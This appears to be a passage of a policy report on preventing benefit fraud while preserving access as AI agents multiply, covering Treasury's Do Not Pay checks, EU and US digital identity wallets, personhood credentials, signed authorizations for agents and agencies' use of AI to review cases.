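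Two large studies from India suggest that neither side is always right. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) found that stricter biometric requirements in the country's largest social protection program reduced corruption, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016), Andhra Pradesh state introduced biometric payment cards in randomly chosen areas of a region of 19 million people, and beneficiaries got their money faster and lost less of it to corruption. A stronger identity check can help the people it covers, but Burris is too optimistic when he treats access and security as the same objective.

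### People with an agent and people without one

AI agents could help many of the people these hurdles keep out. Schmitz and colleagues list tasks well beyond filling in forms, such as watching for benefits a person could claim, remembering the details of a case and checking on its progress. They cite an estimate that about 1 percent of requests to Google's Gemini already involve dealing with government.

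An AI agent could do some of what field offices did before they closed, without making applicants wait in an office. In Los Angeles, it could have read the appointment letter, noticed that the interview conflicted with the applicant's work shift and asked for another time, though the applicant would still have had to do the interview.

A rule that blocked all automation would also block this help, much as a CAPTCHA does. Schmitz and colleagues describe blocking bots from government websites as an obvious response to a surge, but warn that closing digital channels could prevent improvements in access. A broad enough ban could also block services that don't use AI agents, such as GetCalFresh, which simplifies the questions and forwards the answers to the county. GetCalFresh handled about half of Los Angeles' SNAP applications.

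Leaving the hurdles alone causes a different problem, because the people they still keep out may mostly be those without agents. If a form is so long that 40 percent of 10,000 eligible people give up, 6,000 apply. If half of the 10,000 then get agents, and only 5 percent of that half give up, applications rise to 7,750. Of the 2,250 people still missing, 2,000 have no agent.

Now the office, struggling with the extra work, makes the form longer. Six percent of the people with agents give up, as do 60 percent of those without. Applications fall to 6,700. Of the 1,050 people the office deterred, 1,000 had no agent, though the office may see the drop and think it has solved the problem. An eligible person's chance of getting through the form, which used to depend partly on their patience and reading skills, now depends mostly on whether they have an agent.

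Schmitz and colleagues note that the most capable agents are paid services, so wealthier people may benefit first. mySociety is similarly concerned about systems that quietly favor people with more resources. No published study seems to have measured how access to agents varies among people applying for benefits, so any estimate of the gap is a guess. Free chatbots are widespread, and prices may keep falling, but people with worse agents may also get more of the false statements that Propel found on SNAP forms.

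Offices can keep helping people by phone and at the counter if they have no agent or don't want one. They could also offer applicants an AI agent at no charge, and test it much as Los Angeles tested flexible interviews. They would give a random half of applicants access, then compare how many eligible people were approved, how many forms contained errors and how many claims later turned out to be false.

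## Would data matching and digital credentials do better?

An office can check a wage or death record without the applicant doing anything, and it can read a digital credential after the applicant taps a few times on a phone. Neither check relies on a picture or an account that an AI agent could invent. But both depend on what the issuer of the record knew, and both need a fallback for people whose records are wrong or missing.

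### Screening payments against records

The US Treasury's Do Not Pay service lets federal agencies, and states that run federally funded programs, check the people and companies they are about to pay against official and commercial databases. According to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *New Do Not Pay Dataset Strengthens Program Ability to Prevent Improper Payments* (2026), a 2019 law requires agencies to run these checks. The bureau also credits Treasury and Do Not Pay with helping agencies detect, prevent and recover $11.7 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. That figure is hard to interpret because it combines payments that were never made with money that agencies had to recover.

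A newer check produced clearer results. According to *Treasury Expands Do Not Pay to 99% of Federal Programs* (2026), Treasury screened over 1.1 billion payments worth about $3.7 trillion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. It returned about 13,500 payments, worth $175 million, that would have gone to dead people. That was about one payment in 80,000, but the returned payments averaged about $13,000 each.

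The total may not be a good guide to future years. Altus (2026) reported in *Treasury intercepts nearly $99M in federal payments to deceased individuals* that the check caught about 4,900 of the first 885 million payments. If both counts started on the same date, the check caught payments about seven times as often after July as before. Treasury may have added riskier kinds of payments or changed what it counted, but it didn't explain the jump in its October announcement.

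The Cato Institute's *Treasury’s Do Not Pay System Prevents Nearly $100 Million in Payment Errors* compared the July total with the $186 billion in improper payments the government reported for 2025. Even the later figure of $175 million is only about 0.1 percent of that, but a death check can't find most improper payments because they go to living people.

Cato complained in July that only 4 percent of eligible programs made full use of Do Not Pay. By October, Treasury was reporting that 99 percent of programs had access, though they may not all use it. Use is growing, with 2.3 billion records screened in the 2026 fiscal year, up from 641 million the year before.

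Treasury didn't say in its announcement how many of the returned payments were owed to living people. If the death records wrongly matched one payment in a million, about 1,100 of the 13,500 would have been mistakes. Federal law on computer matching generally requires an agency to verify a match and notify the person before cutting off benefits, a protection that will matter more as matching gets faster.

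### Bank accounts, phones and companies

On September 30, 2026, Treasury also began checking who owns the bank account receiving a payment. This check is promising, as it is for student aid refunds, because a ring that sent 50 people's benefits to one account would fail it at least 49 times.

However, Maimon reports that thieves who steal tax refunds often open an account in the victim's name, usually at a digital bank, so the names match. The government is then relying on the bank's identity check, and a fraud ring will look for the bank with the weakest one. The ownership check still makes each attempt harder, because each stolen identity now needs its own account.

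Sharing data between programs can reveal other kinds of reuse. Burris describes one made-up phone number that appeared on 987 applications in a single month, under 207 synthetic identities in 25 states, so some rings are evidently still careless about reuse. By his count, at least 25.2 percent of fraud attempts on government targets hit more than one agency at once. Matching across agencies might connect those attempts, but many of the remaining attempts could look new to every agency.

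Honest people share phones and bank accounts too, so a match should usually prompt a question rather than a rejection. Maimon recommends that staff review suspicious claims of any size, because criminals often test a program with small claims first.

For grants and business loans, Do Not Pay can now check whether a company had an active registration on the day it applied. This should catch companies that never existed or had already closed, but a company registered in order to commit fraud would pass. The registration date may be better evidence, since a company formed two weeks before it applied for a loan deserves a closer look.

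### Legal limits and the surveillance objection

Maimon points out that the law limits Do Not Pay as much as technology does. The service doesn't cover every federal payment, program or data source that he thinks it should. FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (2026) reports that Jim Clifford, who oversees return integrity at the IRS, also complained of "legislative and regulatory constraints" on sharing data between agencies.

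Changing these laws takes time. Congress gave Treasury temporary access to the full federal death records in 2021. It didn't make that access permanent until February 2026, according to KTVU's *Treasury intercepts nearly $99M in federal payments to deceased individuals*. Wider access to tax or bank records will probably be much more contentious, because living people have stronger privacy interests than dead people.

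There are good reasons for the delay. A Treasury matching program that began in June 2026 can compare names, Social Security numbers, home and work addresses, phone numbers and bank account numbers. An official who misused that data or a thief who stole it could learn where someone lives, works and banks. Maimon wants more matching but accepts that it needs access controls, audit logs, limits on what agencies collect and how long they keep it, and a way for applicants to correct errors.

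An office can reduce the risk by asking a narrower question. It could ask the tax agency whether a family's income was below $2,000 a month and receive only a yes or no, instead of copying the tax return. The tax agency would still learn that the family had applied for help. A digital credential can avoid that because the applicant brings the answer to the office.

### How a signed credential works

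*Digital identity wallets* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes the main parties. An issuer, such as a licensing agency, gives a person a credential. The person keeps it in a wallet, normally a phone app, and shows it to a service that relies on it. The service doesn't have to contact the issuer each time, so the issuer need not learn where the person uses the credential.

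Mobile driver's licenses and the EU's planned wallets use broadly the same method:

1. **Issuing.** The wallet creates a pair of linked cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to the issuer, which checks who the person is.
2. **Signing.** For each fact, such as a birth date, the issuer computes a digest *d* = *H*(*s*, *name*, *value*). *H* is a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse, and *s* is a random number. The issuer then signs the list of digests together with the public key.
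3. **Selective disclosure.** The wallet sends the signed list, plus *s*, *name* and *value* for only the facts the person agrees to share. The office recomputes those digests and checks that they are on the list.
4. **Device binding.** The office sends a fresh random number, and the wallet signs it with the private key. Somebody who has copied the credential but not the key can't do this.

The random number *s* keeps the other facts hidden. Without it, an office could compute the digests of all the roughly 36,500 dates in the past century and see which one matched the digest of the hidden birth date.

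The EU Digital Identity Wallet's *Annex 2 High Level Requirements* also require the wallet to show users who is asking for their data and what data they want, and to send nothing until the user agrees. This helps only if people read the request, and a tired applicant may approve whatever the office asks for.

A digital wallet can hold evidence of eligibility as well as identity. Latvia's is meant to include disability certificates and education records, and to use state registers to confirm the holder's rights. A program that accepted only digitally signed medical certificates would reject forged ones, but a doctor willing to sell certificates could still sign a false one.

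The signed list creates a privacy problem because two services that receive the same list can tell they are dealing with the same person. A study for Germany's consumer federation found this risk in the German design, according to Biometric Update's *Germany’s EUDI Wallet push highlights Europe’s implementation gap*. An issuer can reduce the risk by issuing single-use credentials in batches. A stronger solution is an anonymous credential, which lets the wallet prove that it holds a valid signature without showing it. The EDPS notes that anonymous credentials are an old idea that few services have adopted.

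Checking whether a credential has been canceled can also reduce privacy. If an office asks the issuer whether a license is still valid, the issuer learns where the person is applying. BMI's *Privacy and Security*, part of the German government's design documents, allows such checks only if the issuer can't track the user. An office could instead download a list of all canceled credentials, or accept only credentials that expire within days.

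### How far wallets and mobile licenses have got

Every EU country is supposed to offer its residents a digital identity wallet by December 24, 2026. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reports that Gatis Ozols, a senior official in Latvia's digital ministry, said in early December that practically no country would meet the deadline. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that three countries had delivered wallets by mid-September. The two accounts may differ over whether an uncertified wallet counts, since the European Commission is still developing the certification requirements.

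The wallets also have to work with one another. At a testing event in late 2025, 74 percent of 570 tests between participants' systems succeeded, but only 44 percent of 101 tests against the EU's reference software did, according to Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*. A progress report from the Council of the EU nevertheless rates the wallet as the only one of 42 digital policy recommendations to show significant progress.

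Germany plans to launch its wallet on January 2, 2027, with about 40 partners, according to Liang's *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet ‘d-you’* (2026). The first version will let people identify themselves and show credentials, but it won't support legally binding electronic signatures or logins under a pseudonym. Banks, telecoms providers and large online platforms must accept the wallets a year after the launch deadline, according to GDPR Local's *EU Digital Identity Wallet*. Demand is less certain, since 51 percent of French and German consumers surveyed by the identity company IDnow had never heard of the wallets.

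Each U.S. state decides whether to issue mobile licenses. Many airport checkpoints accept them, but it's hard to find a count of benefit offices that do. A state could issue millions of mobile licenses without reducing benefit fraud if its benefit office couldn't read them.

The 2025 identity guidelines from the US standards agency NIST, SP 800-63-4, allow for digital wallets. They also bar identity services from verifying identity with knowledge questions, such as those based on credit history, and call for defenses against injected video. The guidelines are written for federal agencies, so a state unemployment office doesn't generally have to follow them. *AI fraud accelerates US’ shift toward cryptographic digital identity* (Kimery, 2026) reports that Congress and Treasury are also moving toward cryptographic identity.

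### Proving personhood without a name

A regulator collecting public comments may want to confirm that each one comes from a different person without learning who those people are. *Personhood credentials* (2024) proposes that governments or other trusted institutions issue credentials for this purpose, and argues that full identity checks reveal too much for many uses.

Such a scheme needs a way to limit each person to one credential and a way to stop services from linking that person's activities. The second problem has a neat mathematical solution. The wallet holds a secret *k* that the issuer has certified without seeing it, and computes a pseudonym for each service:

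*pseudonym* = *F*(*k*, *service*)

*F* always gives the same result for the same secret and service, but its results for different services look unrelated. The wallet also proves that an issuer certified *k*, without revealing *k*. A regulator could use the name of each proposed rule as the service. A person who commented twice on one rule would then show the same pseudonym both times, but the regulator couldn't connect that person's comments on different rules.

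If the FCC had used digital credentials to limit each person to one comment, the student who flooded it with comments under made-up names could have sent only one that counted. An agent could still write that comment, which seems fine if the person wanted it to.

Making sure that nobody gets two credentials is much harder. An issuer can rely on an existing register, such as a list of passports, but then people missing from the register can't enroll. It can also compare physical traits. World, formerly Worldcoin, scans each newcomer's irises and compares them with those of everyone already enrolled. Regulators in several countries, including Spain and Kenya, have at some point ordered it to stop collecting scans.

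Checking each newcomer against everyone already enrolled requires a very low error rate. If *N* people have enrolled and the system confuses two random people with probability *f*, the chance of wrongly rejecting a newcomer is about *Nf*. With 100 million people enrolled and an error rate of one in a billion, about one newcomer in ten would be told that they already had a credential. Reducing this to one in 10,000 would require an error rate of one in a trillion.

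State wallets might eventually do the same job with less new infrastructure. But Germany has postponed some of their features, including the pseudonymous logins that would be most useful here.

### Fraud, lending and lost phones

| Problem | Mobile license or identity wallet | Personhood credential |
|---|---|---|
| False enrollment | A thief holds a valid credential in the victim's name | One person holds several credentials |
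| Selling or lending | The lender's name is on the claim | The lender stays anonymous |
| Lost phone | The issuer cancels the credential and checks the person again | A new secret can make the person look new to every service |
| No phone or papers | The office offers paper or a visit | The service may have to ask for a name after all |

Someone who enrolls under a stolen identity gets a credential with a genuine signature, and every office will accept it. Germany's design guards against this by checking the holder's electronic identity card when it issues the credential, according to BMI's *Ecosystem Architecture*. The electronic card should be much harder to fake than a photo of a card. Other countries may enroll people differently, and the EU published rules for enrollment only in April 2026. Namirial, which sells digital identity services, considers enrollment the first real test of the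 wallets in its *Status-Check*. EDPS warns that when services accept credentials from several providers, overall security depends on the weakest one. This is a serious concern because each of the 27 EU countries must recognize the wallets the others issue.

A false credential can also be reused. Suppose one costs $2,000. That is more than a single $1,000 claim pays, but if the same credential works in ten programs, it costs $200 per claim. But one program that discovers the fraud can have the credential canceled everywhere, so the ring might lose all ten payments. Programs have to report fraud to the issuer quickly for the cancellation to stop those payments.

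Device binding shows that the right phone is present, but somebody other than its owner may be holding it. A digital wallet can store a photo for a clerk to compare with the holder's face. The European Commission now plans to let citizens opt out of storing one, which would be better for privacy but would make it harder to spot someone using a borrowed phone.

Lending is a bigger problem for personhood credentials. In 2017 the broadband companies' campaign paid about 50 cents per comment. If people lent their credentials for $5 each, 20,000 comments would cost $100,000, which a large company could easily afford. The credentials would still make comments ten times as expensive and force a campaign to find 20,000 willing people, any of whom might tell a reporter. Lending a wallet to a benefit fraudster is much riskier than lending a credential for a comment, because the false claim is in the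 lender's own name.

Recovery after a lost phone is awkward when nobody is supposed to know which pseudonyms belong to whom. If the issuer certifies a new secret, the person gets new pseudonyms and could comment again on the same rule. Somebody who claimed to have lost a phone every month could appear as 12 people in a year. If the person instead restores the old secret from a backup, a thief who steals the backup can impersonate them. With a named credential, if an emailed link is enough to move the wallet to a new phone, an attacker will target the email account rather than the cryptography.

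Ozols says that Latvia's wallet will be optional. That makes sense for people without smartphones, but a thief can also decline the wallet and use a weak fallback route, much as GAO's fictitious applicants did. In Germany, an expert panel convened by the opposition Left Party warned that a clause in the draft wallet law could let a ministry bring back identification by video call without a vote in parliament. Live face swaps would make video identification attractive to fraud rings.

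Credentials can still strengthen the fallback by leaving staff more time for it. Suppose an office has 100,000 honest applicants and 2,000 false ones, and staff can spend five minutes on each. If 90,000 of the honest applicants use wallets that software can check, staff could spend over 42 minutes on each of the remaining 12,000 applicants. But if the office cut staff to match the smaller workload, the fallback would be as weak as before.

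### Letting a person authorize an agent

Most services currently have no good way to tell a parent's AI agent from a fraud ring's, so they can either block both or admit both. Schmitz and colleagues mention restricting what bots may do on government websites as an alternative to blocking them, but an office can't set sensible restrictions without knowing whom an agent is acting for.

A digital wallet could solve much of this. The applicant would use it to sign an authorization listing the agent's public key, the program, the permitted tasks and an expiry date. The agent would sign each request with its private key. The office could check both signatures to confirm that a verified person had authorized this agent to do this task. The person could cancel the authorization at any time.

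A parent might let an agent fill in her SNAP form, upload pay stubs and check on progress for 30 days, but not change her bank details. Her phone would then show her the completed form, and she would sign a digest of that exact version. If the agent changed anything afterward, the signature would no longer match. Requiring her signature would stop an agent from making a legal declaration on its own, but she might still approve the form without reading it, so this wouldn't eliminate the false statements that Propel found.

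Authorization would also help offices interpret other warning signs. A company whose agents file for 50,000 families would send all the applications from a few servers, and software that counts reused devices could not distinguish this from a fraud ring. If every application came with a signed authorization, the office could count applications per family instead of per device. It could also suspend a company whose agents made too many mistakes. A record of what each customer had approved would have been useful when Intuit's software sent states SNAP applications that contained only symbols.

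A thief with a false digital wallet can authorize an agent too, so an authorization is only as trustworthy as the credential behind it. Authorization also doesn't limit volume, and 10,000 honest people with authorized agents can still overwhelm an office. People without wallets would need to give permission on paper or by phone, as SNAP households already can when they appoint a representative.

The idea is similar to power of attorney for human helpers, but it's hard to find a benefit program that accepts a signed authorization from an AI agent. Germany's wallet won't be able to sign legally binding documents when it launches, so it couldn't support the whole process.

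### Forms, automatic payments and agencies' own AI

An office can also replace letters with a form that has fixed fields. This prevents 4,000-page submissions and lets software check the answers against records as they arrive. People with unusual circumstances still need somewhere to explain them, so the office might keep a free-text box with a length limit.

Few governments have made major changes of this kind. Schmitz and colleagues recorded some redesign in 13 of their 84 surges, but only small ones, such as a South Korean service that lets people verify the case numbers in civil lawsuits. Larger changes need money, cooperation between agencies and often new laws, so they can take years.

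The most radical redesign is to pay people without an application, using records the government already holds, which Schmitz and colleagues call "push" delivery. There is no form for an agent to fill in and no interview to miss. A milder version sends people a form with the known facts already entered and asks them to correct any mistakes, which would also give an agent fewer chances to invent facts.

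The United States paid most of its pandemic stimulus checks automatically in 2020, mainly using tax records. The money reached many people quickly, but GAO found that almost 1.1 million payments, worth nearly $1.4 billion, had gone to dead people by the end of April. Treasury now checks death records, which should prevent most such mistakes. People who earned too little to file a tax return were harder to reach, and many had to enter their details on a website. An automatic program therefore still needs an application route for people the records miss.

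Automatic payment would also change what fraud rings attack. With no application to fake, a ring could try to redirect a real person's payment to another account, which the ownership check on bank accounts would help prevent. A ring could also file a false tax return so that government records showed an invented person as eligible. To catch this, a tax agency would need to compare the return with employers' reports before another program relied on it.

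Agencies can use AI to deal with the applications that remain. Governments introduced AI tools in response to 21 of the 84 surges, more often than they added friction. British planning officials, for example, have used them to sort opinions in large numbers of public comments. Nearly all of these tools handled a single step. Laws in many places restrict fully automated decisions, and an agency that depends on one supplier's model may find it hard to switch to another.

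The IRS is testing an AI agent on suspected fraud cases. Its existing software flags unusual tax returns, and the agent would read the taxpayer's reply, summarize it and assemble the case for an employee to decide. Clifford told FedScoop that people would always make the judgments. He also called the agency's defenses against identity theft refund fraud "99% accurate", but that figure doesn't measure how many honest taxpayers wait longer for a refund because the software flagged them.

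Keeping a person in charge limits how much time the agent can save. If an employee spends 30 minutes reading a file and 10 minutes deciding, and the agent cuts the reading to 5 minutes, the employee can handle about 2.7 times as many cases. Even if the reading took no time, the gain would be only fourfold. An employee who relied on the agent's summary without looking at the file would go faster, but the agent would be making much of the decision. The agent might miss the one important sentence in a long letter, or a dishonest applicant might write the letter to mislead it.

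An agency could measure this by having experienced staff read a random sample of files in full and decide each case without seeing the agent's summary. If they reached a different decision in 5 percent of cases, the agency could check whether the summaries caused the errors and whom they hurt. Meanwhile, it should keep its page limits, because applicants' agents have little reason to write short letters once an agency's agent is reading them.
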